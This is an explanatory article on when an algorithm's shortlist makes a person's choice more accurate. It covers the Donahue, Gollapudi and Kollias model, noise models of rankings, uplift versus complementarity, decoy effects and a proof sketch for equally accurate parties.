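# When an algorithm's shortlist makes human choices more accurate

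## An algorithm narrows the options and a person chooses

In many decisions, a program cuts a long list of options down to a few, and a person picks one of them. A doctor might face ten possible diagnoses for a patient, see the three that a program ranks highest, and choose one of those. Route planners and film recommendations work in much the same way.

When the program strikes seven diagnoses off the list, it removes up to seven wrong answers the doctor could have picked. But it sometimes strikes off the right one, and then the doctor can't choose correctly. It isn't obvious in advance whether the doctor will be right more often with the shortlist than without it, especially when the program is no better at diagnosis than the doctor.

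*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2024) models this question mathematically. The two lists are the program's ranking of the options and the person's own. The main result is that a person choosing from a shortlist of intermediate length can be more accurate than either the person or the program alone, even when the two are equally accurate. The paper first circulated in 2023, and the final version appeared in March 2024 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence. Donahue (2023), then a doctoral student at Cornell, published a plain-language summary under the same title in December 2023.

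### The model, step by step

The n items are labeled x1 to xn, from best to worst. For the doctor, the items are diagnoses and x1 is the disease the patient has. Neither the algorithm nor the person has access to the true order. Each has a ranking of all n items that resembles the true order but contains errors that vary at random from case to case.

The program first ranks the items and keeps the top k. The person sees these items without their ranking. For example, a doctor sees which three diagnoses made the shortlist, but not which one the program ranked first. The person then picks the shortlisted item that is highest in their own ranking.

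Suppose the correct answer is x1. The program ranks x2 first, x1 second and x3 third, while the doctor ranks x4 first and x1 second. Working alone, the program would choose x2 and the doctor x4, and both would be wrong. But x4 isn't on the program's shortlist and x1 is, so the doctor chooses x1.

In this model, the doctor ranks the options the same way with or without the program, so x2 doesn't move up for being on the shortlist. The program can help or harm only by removing options.

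The algorithm working alone and the person working alone are both special cases. When k = 1, the person sees only one item, so the result is the algorithm's. When k = n, the algorithm has removed nothing, so the result is the person's. The two should work together if some k between 2 and n − 1 finds x1 more often than both k = 1 and k = n.

### What counts as doing better

Solo accuracy is the probability that one party, working alone, picks x1. Joint accuracy is the probability that the person picks x1 from the shortlist. Coverage is the probability that x1 is on the shortlist in the first place. The person can't pick an item that isn't there, so

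joint accuracy = coverage × probability that the person picks x1 when the shortlist contains it.

Joint accuracy therefore cannot exceed coverage. A longer shortlist raises this limit, but it also gives the person more wrong items to choose from.

The person and the algorithm achieve uplift if they are more accurate together than the person is alone. If a doctor alone is right in 60% of cases and the shortlist contains the right diagnosis in 90%, the doctor has to pick it in more than two thirds of the cases where it is on the shortlist (0.60 / 0.90). Below two thirds, the shortlist makes the doctor less accurate.

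Complementarity is the stricter standard because the pair has to be more accurate than both the person alone and the algorithm alone. The idea of complementary performance goes back to Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), who asked in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* when a team achieves it. Other researchers call this synergy. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, write it as two inequalities, one against the human and one against the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, also use the term, and they call a gain over the person alone "human augmentation".

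For a single person, uplift is a weaker test than complementarity. Complementarity requires the person using the algorithm to beat both the person alone and the algorithm alone, while uplift requires only the first. If the algorithm is less accurate than the person, anything that beats the person also beats the algorithm, so the two tests are equivalent. If the algorithm is much more accurate, the person could achieve uplift just by copying its answers.

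Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. Seeing the prediction raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but the AI alone was still more accurate. In an experiment of the same design with photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, so the combination was more accurate than either alone.

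The hotel result is closer to the average. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments and found that pairs of a person and an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. Their follow-up, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code the studies. It covers 1,955 comparisons, mostly from newer experiments with generative AI, and finds a gain of 0.53 and a loss of 0.35. The loss rests on only 171 comparisons because few experimenters also tested the AI alone, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Since the pooled experiments cover many kinds of help, they are weak evidence about shortlists in particular, but good evidence that a gain over the person alone does not imply a gain over the AI too.

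Which test matters depends on whether the algorithm could do the job by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that legal, ethical or safety reasons sometimes rule out full automation, and then the sensible comparison is with the person alone. A hospital that will always want a doctor to make the diagnosis should care about uplift. Where full automation is an option, a pair that falls short of complementarity is hard to justify on accuracy, because the better of the two would be at least as accurate alone.

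Uplift is a stricter requirement when there are many users. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) requires that every type of person gain, which an average can't establish. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) likewise distinguishes complementarity across a population from complementarity for each individual in it.

### Two models of noisy rankings

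To calculate any of these probabilities one needs a rule for how the errors arise. Donahue and colleagues do most of their mathematics with the Mallows model, which the statistician Colin Mallows proposed in 1957. It measures how wrong a ranking is by counting inversions, that is, pairs of items in the wrong order. The ranking x2, x1, x3 has one inversion and the fully reversed x3, x2, x1 has three. The probability of a ranking is

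P(ranking) = exp(−φ × number of inversions) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the exponential terms over all possible rankings, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number φ (phi) is the accuracy parameter. At φ = 0 every ranking is equally likely and the party is guessing. As φ grows, the true order crowds out all the others. Each further inversion multiplies the probability by the same factor, exp(−φ), which is about 0.37 at φ = 1. At that setting a party puts two neighbours in the true order the right way round 73% of the time.

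Three items have six possible rankings:

| Ranking | Inversions | Weight before dividing by Z | Probability at φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0 | 1 | 48.6% |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1 | exp(−φ) | 17.9% |
| x2, x1, x3 | 1 | exp(−φ) | 17.9% |
| x2, x3, x1 | 2 | exp(−2φ) | 6.6% |
| x3, x1, x2 | 2 | exp(−2φ) | 6.6% |
| x3, x2, x1 | 3 | exp(−3φ) | 2.4% |

A party with φ = 1 puts x1 first in the top two rows, so its solo accuracy is 66.5%. If this party is the algorithm and shows two items, it leaves out x1 only in the two rankings that put x1 last, so coverage is 91.0%.

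Such figures are quick to compute for any n. With the order of the other items fixed, putting x1 first creates no inversions, putting it second creates one, and putting it third creates two. The probability that x1 lands in place j is therefore proportional to exp(−φ(j − 1)), whatever the order of the rest. For ten diagnoses at φ = 1, this gives a solo accuracy of 63% and a coverage of 95% for a shortlist of three. Going from three diagnoses to ten lowers solo accuracy by only about three points, because the model makes it very unlikely that an item from the bottom of the true order turns up at the top. That is a strong assumption about how people err. For diagnoses, the order below x1 is also somewhat artificial, since all the other diagnoses are wrong, and is best read as ranking them by how plausible they look.

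The random utility model starts from values instead of positions. Each item has a true value, the party sees that value plus a random error, and it sorts the items by what it sees. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. Two items are more likely to be ranked in the wrong order the closer their true values are, however many other items lie between them.

If the random errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right), the model takes a convenient form, the Plackett-Luce model. One can build the ranking from the top down. The chance that item i takes first place is

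exp(vi / β) / (sum of exp(v / β) over all items),

where vi is its value and β sets the size of the errors. The same rule fills second place from the items that remain, then third place, and the probability of the whole ranking is the product of these steps. A larger β means more noise. (Song and colleagues remark in passing that the true ranking becomes more likely as β increases, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

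Two parties can be equally accurate alone but differ in how well they make a shortlist or choose from one. With three items valued at 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the Plackett-Luce model puts x1 first in 66.5% of cases, as the Mallows model does at φ = 1. Four of the six rankings keep the probabilities in the table, and only the two that begin with x2 change. The order x2, x1, x3 rises from 17.9% to 21.6%, and x2, x3, x1 falls from 6.6% to 2.9%. These changes raise coverage with two items shown from 91.0% to 94.7%, and the accuracy of a person choosing between only x1 and x3 from 84% to 88%.

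Donahue and colleagues proved their results for the Mallows model and found the same broad patterns in simulations with random utility models. Song and colleagues' analysis is more general. Much of it assumes little about the noise except that putting a correctly ordered pair into the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, which is true of both the Mallows and the Plackett-Luce models.

### What the model takes for granted

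The first premise is that the person has to choose from the shortlist. Donahue's example is an overworked hiring manager with 500 applications, time for ten interviews and an AI tool that picks the ten. In practice the manager has to choose from those ten, since they will never read the other 490 applications. A doctor given a shortlist of three diseases, however, could still name a fourth. This would correct some cases in which the program had dropped the right answer, but it would cause errors in others in which the program had removed the doctor's mistaken favourite.

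The model also treats the two rankings as independent. Given the true order, the program's mistakes on a patient don't help predict whether the doctor will make one. Campagner and colleagues use a similar assumption as a baseline for human and AI judgments, and describe it as an idealised setting in which neither party has seen the other's output. Donahue gives two reasons why independence may fail. The person and the algorithm may rely on similar information, and people tend to assume that the items at the top of a list are better, which she calls anchoring. Showing the shortlist as an unordered set removes one way the program's order could influence the person, but shared information would remain a problem.

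Donahue and colleagues assume that the person and the algorithm are looking for the same best item. This suits diagnosis, because the patient's disease doesn't depend on who is judging. It doesn't suit choosing a film, and Song and colleagues model users and algorithms that rank by different preferences. They note that the accuracy of the algorithm alone has no clear meaning in that setting, so uplift fits better than complementarity. Donahue and colleagues also count only x1, the best item, as a success, which Song and colleagues call top-item recovery. A doctor who names the second most plausible disease therefore scores no better than one who names the least plausible. In hiring, a second-best choice can still be useful, and Donahue and colleagues mention the chance of finding a "good" item as another goal worth studying.

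Last, the list length k is fixed, so the program shows three diagnoses whether the case is easy or hard. A program could instead show more options when its predictions are less certain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports experiments comparing such lists with lists of fixed length.

### Advice, deferral and voting

Much research on people working with AI concerns a different arrangement, in which the program recommends one answer and the person accepts or overrules it. The person keeps all n options, whereas a shortlist with k = 1 would leave only one. The person also has to judge when to trust the program, which is hard. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In the shortlist model the person doesn't have to judge when to trust the program and only has to rank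 the k items well.

Other researchers study how to hand over whole cases, an approach called learning to defer. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes the question in this approach as whether the model or the human should decide a given case. Only one judgment counts for each patient, so the answer is wrong if both would have got that patient wrong. With a shortlist, both work on every patient, and two wrong first choices can still lead to the right answer, as they did for the doctor who moved down from x4 to x1. This requires at least three options. With only two, a model and a person who are both wrong must have picked the same item, and the person will pick it again from any shortlist.

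Donahue and colleagues mention voting as a possible extension of their model. With voting, both rankings would affect the choice from the shortlist. Suppose the program ranks the three shortlisted diagnoses x1, x3, x2 and the doctor ranks them x2, x1, x3. If the vote adds up each diagnosis's positions and the lowest total wins, x1 wins with 3, against 4 for x2 and 5 for x3. Under the shortlist rule the doctor picks x2, because the program's preference for x1 has no effect once all three diagnoses are on the list.

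## How a shortlist helps the chooser and how it hurts

Since joint accuracy is coverage times the probability that the person picks x1 when the shortlist contains it, uplift requires

coverage > solo accuracy / probability that the person picks x1 when the shortlist contains it.

If a doctor is right 60% of the time alone and picks the right diagnosis from 80% of the shortlists that contain it, the shortlists make the doctor more accurate only when their coverage, the share that contain the right diagnosis, is above 75%. If the doctor picks the right diagnosis from only 65% of the shortlists that contain it, coverage has to be above 92%. The more a shortlist containing the right diagnosis improves the doctor's choice, the more often the program can leave that diagnosis out and still make the doctor more accurate overall.

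### Gains and losses

A shortlist can change whether the doctor is right about a patient in only two ways. A gain happens when the doctor ranked one or more wrong diagnoses above x1, and the program keeps x1 and removes all of them. A loss happens when the doctor ranked x1 first and the program removes it. Uplift is therefore the probability of a gain minus the probability of a loss.

Donahue and colleagues sort cases in the same way, into "good events" and "bad events". They compare the pair with the algorithm rather than with the person because this simplifies their proofs, and they note that the same definitions also work for a comparison with the person.

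A shortlist corrects a doctor's error only if it removes every wrong diagnosis the doctor ranks above the right one, x1, but it can cause an error just by leaving out x1. When the doctor's and the program's errors are independent, the probability of a loss is the doctor's solo accuracy times the probability that the program leaves out x1. With a coverage of 95%, a doctor who is right 60% of the time alone loses 3 percentage points and has 40 points of errors that the shortlist might correct. A doctor who is right 95% of the time loses 4.75 points and has only 5 points of errors to correct. A very accurate doctor therefore needs a program that almost never drops the right diagnosis.

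In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call a loss of this kind counterfactual harm. Their method keeps the frequency of harm below a limit that the user sets. Using data from two experiments with people, they found a trade-off between harm and accuracy. One possible reason is that a program that shows every option causes neither losses nor gains.

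### Three options and a shortlist of two

Suppose there are three possible diagnoses and the program rules out one. The doctor and the program both follow the Mallows model with φ = 1, so each alone is right 66.5% of the time. The percentages in this example are calculated from the model, not measured.

The program strikes off whichever diagnosis it ranks last. That is x3 in 66.5% of cases, x2 in 24.5% and x1 in 9.0%, which gives the coverage of 91.0%. The doctor ranks x1 above x2 73.1% of the time and above x3 84.4% of the time. Joint accuracy is therefore

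66.5% × 73.1% + 24.5% × 84.4% = 69.3%.

Dividing the doctor's accuracy with the shortlist by the program's coverage shows that the doctor picks x1 from 76.1% of the shortlists that contain it. To improve on the doctor's unaided accuracy of 66.5%, the program therefore needs a coverage above 66.5 / 76.1, or 87.4%. Its coverage is higher than that, and the doctor's accuracy rises by 2.8 points.

The gains and losses give the same answer. The doctor has two ways to gain:

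- The doctor ranks the diagnoses x2, x1, x3 and the program strikes off x2. This has a probability of 17.9% × 24.5%, or 4.4%.
- The doctor ranks them x3, x1, x2 and the program strikes off x3. This has a probability of 6.6% × 66.5%, also 4.4%.

The two probabilities are equal for opposite reasons. The doctor often mistakes x2 for the best diagnosis, but the program rarely removes x2 because it also tends to rank x2 highly. The doctor rarely puts x3 first, but when that happens the program removes x3 two times out of three. The gains total 8.8 points, and the losses are 66.5% × 9.0%, or 6.0 points.

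The shortlist corrects about a quarter of the doctor's errors but turns 9% of the doctor's right answers into wrong ones. The largest group of remaining errors (11.9 points) comes from patients for whom the doctor ranks the diagnoses x2, x1, x3 and the program removes x3. Removing x3 doesn't change the doctor's choice, because the doctor already ranked it last.

There are as many ways to gain from the shortlist as to lose, so the number of ways doesn't explain why the gains outweigh the losses when the program is no more accurate than the doctor. Each party has six possible rankings, which makes 36 combinations, and four of these are gains and four are losses. The counts have to match because two parties who guess at random can't help each other. With n options and k on the shortlist, random guessing gives a coverage of k/n and a 1/k chance of picking x1 from a shortlist that contains it.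 The product is 1/n, the same as guessing alone.

The difference lies in how likely the combinations are. Each gain has a matching loss, which one finds by swapping x1 with the doctor's first choice in both rankings:

| Gain: doctor | Gain: program | Probability | Matching loss: doctor | Matching loss: program | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2, x1, x3 | x1, x3, x2 | 3.2% | x1, x2, x3 | x2, x3, x1 | 3.2% |
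| x2, x1, x3 | x3, x1, x2 | 1.2% | x1, x2, x3 | x3, x2, x1 | 1.2% |
| x3, x1, x2 | x1, x2, x3 | 3.2% | x1, x3, x2 | x3, x2, x1 | 0.4% |
| x3, x1, x2 | x2, x1, x3 | 1.2% | x1, x3, x2 | x2, x3, x1 | 1.2% |

Three of the four pairs cancel exactly, so the whole uplift of 2.8 points comes from the third row. In that row, the gain occurs when the program gets the entire order right, and the loss occurs when it gets the entire order backwards, which is about 20 times less likely. The doctor's ranking is less likely in the gain than in the loss, but only by a factor of 2.7. Donahue and colleagues use a similar swap to prove that a shortlist of two always produces complementarity when the parties are equally accurate and follow the Mallows model.

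The uplift depends heavily on the noise model. If both parties follow the Plackett-Luce model with values of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, each alone is still right 66.5% of the time, but joint accuracy rises to 72.9%, an uplift of 6.3 points instead of 2.8. The program now ranks x1 last in only 5.3% of cases, which cuts the losses to 3.6 points, and the gains rise to 9.9 points.

### Removing the errors that tempt the person

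A person who follows the Plackett-Luce model keeps the same relative odds between any two options, whatever else is available. If a doctor picks x1 four times as often as x3 when choosing among ten diagnoses, the doctor also picks x1 four times as often when x1 and x3 are the only options. Economists and psychologists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives and the choice rule multinomial logit. The probability of picking x1 from a shortlist is x1's share of the person's unaided choices divided by the combined share of everything on the shortlist.

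Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, used the rule to predict how experts would choose from shortlists. They estimated the shares from records of how often people mistake one label for another.

Suppose a doctor working alone picks the right diagnosis 60% of the time and three wrong ones 25%, 10% and 5% of the time. If the shortlist contains the right diagnosis and the 25% error, which together account for 85% of the doctor's unaided choices, the doctor picks the right one with probability 60 / 85, or 70.6%. The shortlist then improves accuracy only if its coverage, the probability that it contains the right diagnosis, is above 60 / 70.6, or 85%. The solo accuracy cancels out, so coverage has to exceed the share of the doctor's unaided choices that fall inside the shortlist.

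If the shortlist contains the 10% error instead of the 25% error, the required coverage falls to 70%. The table lists every shortlist of two or three diagnoses that includes the right one, with the joint accuracy each would give at 90% coverage.

| Wrong diagnoses on the shortlist | Coverage needed for uplift | Chance of picking the right one | Joint accuracy at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% error | 85% | 70.6% | 63.5% |
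| 10% error | 70% | 85.7% | 77.1% |
| 5% error | 65% | 92.3% | 83.1% |
| 25% and 10% errors | 95% | 63.2% | 56.8% |
| 25% and 5% errors | 90% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| 10% and 5% errors | 75% | 80.0% | 72.0% |

Removing the most tempting error matters more than making the list short. A shortlist of three without the 25% error needs only 75% coverage to match the doctor's unaided accuracy of 60%, while a shortlist of two that keeps that error needs 85%. Removing only the 5% error at 90% coverage lowers the doctor's accuracy from 60% to 56.8%, because the 10% risk of removing the right answer outweighs the benefit of removing a mistake the doctor seldom makes.

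The doctor's 60% accuracy is an average over patients, which makes shortlists look better than they are. Suppose half the patients are easy and the doctor is always right about them. For the hard half, the doctor picks the right diagnosis 20% of the time and the three wrong ones 50%, 20% and 10% of the time. The averages are still 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. If the shortlist contains the right diagnosis and the wrong one picked 10% of the time on average, the doctor is right about all of the easy patients and half of the hard ones. That is 75% overall instead of 85.7%, so the share of shortlists that must include the right diagnosis to match the doctor's unaided accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. Straitouri and colleagues also tried a version of their model that separates cases by difficulty.

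Exams partly test the claim about tempting errors, because examiners sometimes shorten the list of answers and always keep the right one. In *Decreasing the options' number in multiple choice questions*, Al-lawama and Kumwenda (2023) gave 50 paediatrics questions to final-year medical students in Jordan. They randomly assigned students to a version with five answers per question or one with three, which left out the two wrong answers they expected to tempt students least. Students with five answers got 73% right and students with three got 75%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The logit rule would predict a two-point rise if the removed answers had together attracted about 3% of choices. Only 53 students finished the test, which they took online and without supervision, so the study could easily have missed a somewhat larger effect.

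*Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations* reports a similar result from a simulation on five medical examinations. Reducing the number of wrong answers to three raised scores slightly, and reducing it to two raised them more. The simulation had to assume what candidates would do when their chosen answer was removed, and it can't test that assumption.

Wrong answers also vary widely in how tempting they are. Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009), in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, examined 514 questions from nursing tests, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. They counted a wrong answer as working only if at least 5% of students chose it and strong students did not choose it more often than weak students did. In 47% of the questions, at most one wrong answer met both conditions. If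 diagnoses are like this, removing one well-chosen error could provide most of the benefit of a shortlist. But a useful program has to remove the errors that the doctor would have picked, unlike examiners, who remove the answers that nobody picks.

### Where the removed choices go

Under the logit rule, when the program removes an option, the people who would have chosen it spread over the remaining options in proportion to each option's popularity. Similar options break this pattern because they split the people who like that kind of option, which *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (2019) describes as the similarity effect.

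Suppose the 25% error and the 10% error are two closely related infections. If the program removes the 25% error, the doctors who favoured it will mostly move to the other infection. If they all do, the 10% error becomes a 35% error. With a shortlist of the right diagnosis and the other infection, the doctor then picks the right one with probability 60 / 95, or 63%, and coverage must be 95% instead of 70% for uplift. If the removed error instead closely resembles the right diagnosis, most of its 25 points could go to the right diagnosis, and the shortlist would help more than the logit rule predicts.

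Straitouri and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving a fraction p of the removed errors' share to the wrong options still on the shortlist. When p = 0, the logit rule holds. For the shortlist with only the 10% error, p = 0.5 adds 15 points to that error's share, half of the 30 that the program removed, and the coverage needed rises from 70% to 85%. When p = 1, the wrong options get all of the removed share, and the doctor picks the right diagnosis 60% of the time from any shortlist that contains it, unless it is the only option. Since coverage is below 100%, the doctor then does worse with the shortlist than without it.

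In their simulations with photographs, however, the shortlists still raised accuracy at p = 1. The programs were 93% to 96% accurate on their own, and many of their shortlists contained only the right label, so there was no wrong option left to pick. A less accurate program would produce fewer such shortlists. The choosers were also simulated, using error rates from real people's unaided answers, so the results show what would follow from a given p but not which p is realistic.

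### Can removing a wrong option make the choice worse?

Even at p = 1, removing a wrong option from a shortlist that contains x1 doesn't make the doctor less likely to pick x1. This premise is called monotonicity, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) give two versions of it in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. Interventional monotonicity means that if two shortlists both contain the right answer and one is part of the other, people are right on average at least as often with the smaller one. Counterfactual monotonicity means that, in each decision, a person who finds the right answer on the larger list would also have found it on the smaller one.

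In Donahue and colleagues' model, the chooser has a fixed private ranking, which guarantees both the interventional and the counterfactual versions. If x1 ranks highest among five shortlisted diagnoses, it also ranks highest among any three of them that include it. The logit rule guarantees only the interventional version. Removing a wrong option makes x1 more likely to be chosen, because x1's weight is divided by a smaller total. But a doctor who judges afresh each time could pick x1 from five diagnoses and, by chance, miss it among three.

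If monotonicity fails, a shortlist can also hurt in another way. A doctor who would have picked x1 without a shortlist may pick something else from a shortlist that includes x1, because a wrong option is missing. In the three-option example, the doctor picks x1 from 76.1% of the shortlists that contain it and needs 73.1% (66.5 / 91.0) to be as accurate as when choosing alone. If missing options lowered the 76.1% by just over three points, the uplift would disappear.

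Nobody can test the counterfactual version directly, because a person who has judged a case can't judge it again as if for the first time. The interventional version can be tested. In Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's experiment, people were more accurate with smaller sets, except when the images were very easy.

### Decoys and other context effects

Research on consumer choice uses a condition called regularity, which is closely related to monotonicity. Under regularity, adding an option never raises the probability of choosing any of the others. Interventional monotonicity applies the same condition only to the right answer. Regularity is weaker than independence of irrelevant alternatives because it allows an added option to change the relative odds of choosing the others, as long as none of them becomes more likely to be chosen.

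Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, reported that adding an inferior option can lead more people to choose an option already on offer. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, beers, television sets and other products. In each pair, neither product was better on both listed features. For example, one beer might cost 80 cents less and the other might score 20 points higher on quality. The experimenters then added a decoy, such as a third beer that was worse than the cheap one and no cheaper. Almost nobody chose the decoy, but more people chose the product it resembled, which researchers call the target.

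Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The target's share was 53% without the decoy and 56% with it. Comparisons between different groups of students gave larger effects, and one car's share rose from 44% to 66%. Huber and colleagues suggest that comparing the same students' choices understates the effect because some students may have repeated their earlier answers. They offer several explanations for the effect, including that a very low-quality beer may make the quality gap between the other two look small, or may give people an easy comparison that the cheap beer wins.

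A shortlist may hurt the chooser if the program removes a decoy that was helping them pick the right answer. For example, a doctor might favour x1, the right answer, partly because x3 looks like a poorer version of it. *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* describes a similar problem with the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more attractive when a more extreme one makes it the middle choice. If x1 is the middle choice and the program removes the extreme option, x1 loses this advantage.

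Decoy effects are hard to find when product features aren't given as numbers, though. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 19 experiments in which people experienced at least one feature directly, such as by sight or taste, or got a description of it without numbers. The decoy didn't increase the target's share in any of them. In one, people tasted cherry and grape drinks, and adding a watered-down grape drink lowered the share choosing normal grape from 53% to 39%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

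They then changed only the format. When the chances of winning a gamble were written as numbers, a decoy raised the target's share from 14% to 28%. When they were drawn as shaded parts of a wheel, the share went from 24% to 26%, which is not a reliable change. With television sets, a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when picture quality was given as numerical ratings, but did not raise it when picture quality was shown in photographs.

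The decoy effect may not appear even when options are described with numbers. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) found no such effect in choices between lotteries, although almost everyone recognised the decoy as worse and avoided it. If the effect matters for shortlists at all, it seems more likely to occur with a route planner that lists minutes and tolls than with a program that helps people label photographs.

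Some decoys make people less likely to choose the option they resemble. *Deviations of rational choice* illustrates this repulsion effect with someone choosing between an orange and a fruit-flavoured candy bar. Adding a clementine that is starting to go mouldy may draw attention to how quickly citrus fruit spoils and push the person toward the candy bar. In such cases, a program that removed a poor version of the right answer would also help by removing something that puts people off the right answer.

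These choices are all matters of taste, unlike a diagnosis, which is right or wrong. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* also lists reports of decoy effects in inference and perception, but the perceptual results conflict. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, argue that the results conflict because not all decoys are both clearly worse than the target and hard to compare with its competitor. They first tested how well people could spot that the decoy was the worse of two shapes. People did better when it was paired with the target than with the competitor, by 18 points for stars but only 8.5 points for rectangles.

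With three stars on the screen, 42 students chose the target in 53.7% of the trials in which they chose either the target or its competitor. Without a decoy effect, this would be 50%. Rath and colleagues found no effect with rectangles in the same triangular layout. The result for stars is good evidence against independence of irrelevant alternatives but weaker evidence against regularity. If people would split evenly between the target and the competitor without the decoy, the target's share of all trials exceeds 50% only if they choose the decoy in less than about 7% of trials. The target and the competitor were also designed to be equally good, so neither was the right answer. A doctor who can clearly see that x1 is better than x2 should be harder to sway.

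Shortlists will often remove decoys, because decoys are weak options and the program strikes off weak options. Removing a decoy makes the doctor less accurate only if it was a poor version of x1 and so favoured x1. If x3 is a poor version of x2, removing it takes away a reason to choose x2, and the doctor becomes more accurate. Across many patients the two effects should partly cancel. The three-point shift that Huber and colleagues found in the same students would be about enough to erase the uplift in the three-option example, but only if nearly every removed option had favoured x1.

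## Equal and unequal accuracy

In the three-option example, the doctor and the program were equally accurate, and a shortlist of two raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.3%. Donahue and colleagues prove a general version of this result in their Theorem 1. If a person and an algorithm follow independent Mallows models with the same φ above zero, and the algorithm shows exactly two items out of three or more, the pair finds x1 more often than either would alone.

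### Two equally accurate parties

The good and bad events in the proof are gains and losses measured against the program instead of the doctor. Since the program and the doctor are equally accurate alone, a pair that is more accurate than one is also more accurate than the other.

A good event is a case in which the pair picks x1 and the program alone would not have. A bad event is a case in which the program ranks x1 first and the doctor picks something else from the shortlist. In all other cases the pair does as well or as badly as the program, so

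joint accuracy = program's solo accuracy + P(good event) − P(bad event).

Donahue and colleagues match every good event with one bad event and check that the bad event is never the more likely of the two. For a shortlist of two, the argument goes like this:

1. In a good event, x1 is on the shortlist but the program doesn't rank it first. With two places on the list, the program must have ranked some wrong item, xj, first and x1 second. The doctor must rank x1 above xj, or they would have picked xj.
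2. Swap x1 and xj in both rankings and leave every other item where it is. The program now ranks x1 first and xj second, while the doctor ranks xj above x1 and picks it. That is a bad event. Swapping the two items back restores the good event, so the matching is one to one.
3. Count the program's inversions. Before the swap, x1 and xj were neighbours in the wrong order, and now they are in the right order. The program's ranking has exactly one inversion fewer.
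4. Count the doctor's inversions. Suppose xj was d places below x1. Moving x1 down d places puts d worse items above it, which adds d inversions. Moving xj up past the d − 1 items in between removes at most d − 1. The doctor's ranking therefore has at least one inversion more.
5. Add the two counts. The total number of inversions stays the same or rises. Because the two parties err independently and share the same φ, the probability of a pair of rankings depends only on that total, and the bad event is at most as likely as the good one.

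The last step depends on equal accuracy. If one party were more accurate (had a higher φ), an inversion in its ranking would lower the probability more than an inversion in the other's, and the two changes would no longer cancel.

With three options there are six good events and six bad ones:

| Good: program | Good: doctor | Bad: program | Bad: doctor | Total inversions, good | Total inversions, bad |
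|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2, x1, x3 | x1, x2, x3 | x1, x2, x3 | x2, x1, x3 | 1 | 1 |
| x2, x1, x3 | x1, x3, x2 | x1, x2, x3 | x2, x3, x1 | 2 | 2 |
| x2, x1, x3 | x3, x1, x2 | x1, x2, x3 | x3, x2, x1 | 3 | 3 |
| x3, x1, x2 | x1, x2, x3 | x1, x3, x2 | x3, x2, x1 | 2 | 4 |
| x3, x1, x2 | x1, x3, x2 | x1, x3, x2 | x3, x1, x2 | 3 | 3 |
| x3, x1, x2 | x2, x1, x3 | x1, x3, x2 | x2, x3, x1 | 3 | 3 |

Five of the six pairs cancel, so the whole gain comes from the fourth row, where the program mistakenly puts x3 first and the doctor has the entire order right. At φ = 1, this good event has a probability of 3.2% and the bad event paired with it has a probability of 0.4%, so the difference is again 2.8 points.

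Proving a strict gain requires at least one such unequal pair for every n. Donahue and colleagues use the case where the program ranks the worst item first and x1 second, while the doctor ranks x1 first and the worst item last. Swapping these two items removes one inversion from the program's ranking and adds 2n − 3 to the doctor's, which is more than one when n is at least 3.

They also point out that the proof uses very little of the Mallows model. It works for any noise model in which the swap never makes a pair of rankings more likely. The Plackett-Luce version of the example, with values of 2, 1 and 0, meets this condition. In that version, the good event is strictly more likely in four of the six rows instead of one, which is why the uplift is 6.3 points instead of 2.8.

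Step 3 of the argument needs a shortlist of two. On a longer list, x1 can be third or lower in the program's ranking, and swapping it with the program's first item can remove several inversions at once. Suppose there are four options and the program shows three. The program ranks them x4, x2, x1, x3 and the doctor ranks them x1, x4, x2, x3. The doctor picks x1, so this is a good event, with six inversions in total. Swapping x1 and x4 gives the program x1, x2, x4, x3 and the doctor x4, x1, x2, x3, a bad event with only four inversions. At φ = 1 this bad event is about seven times as likely as the good one. The pairing argument therefore fails, but the result may still hold because other pairs could make up the difference.

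### Longer shortlists

Song and colleagues prove in Lemma 6 that equally accurate parties achieve uplift for every k between 1 and n. When both parties are looking for the same best item, the algorithm alone is exactly as accurate as the person alone, so the uplift is also complementarity.

The proof compares the program's shortlist with one the doctor could have drawn up without help. A doctor working alone could write down their own top k diagnoses and then pick the best of those, and would end up with the same first choice as they would without making a list. The doctor's list and the program's list come from the same Mallows distribution, so any set of k diagnoses is equally likely to make up either list. If the program's list helps more, it must be because the doctor chooses better from it.

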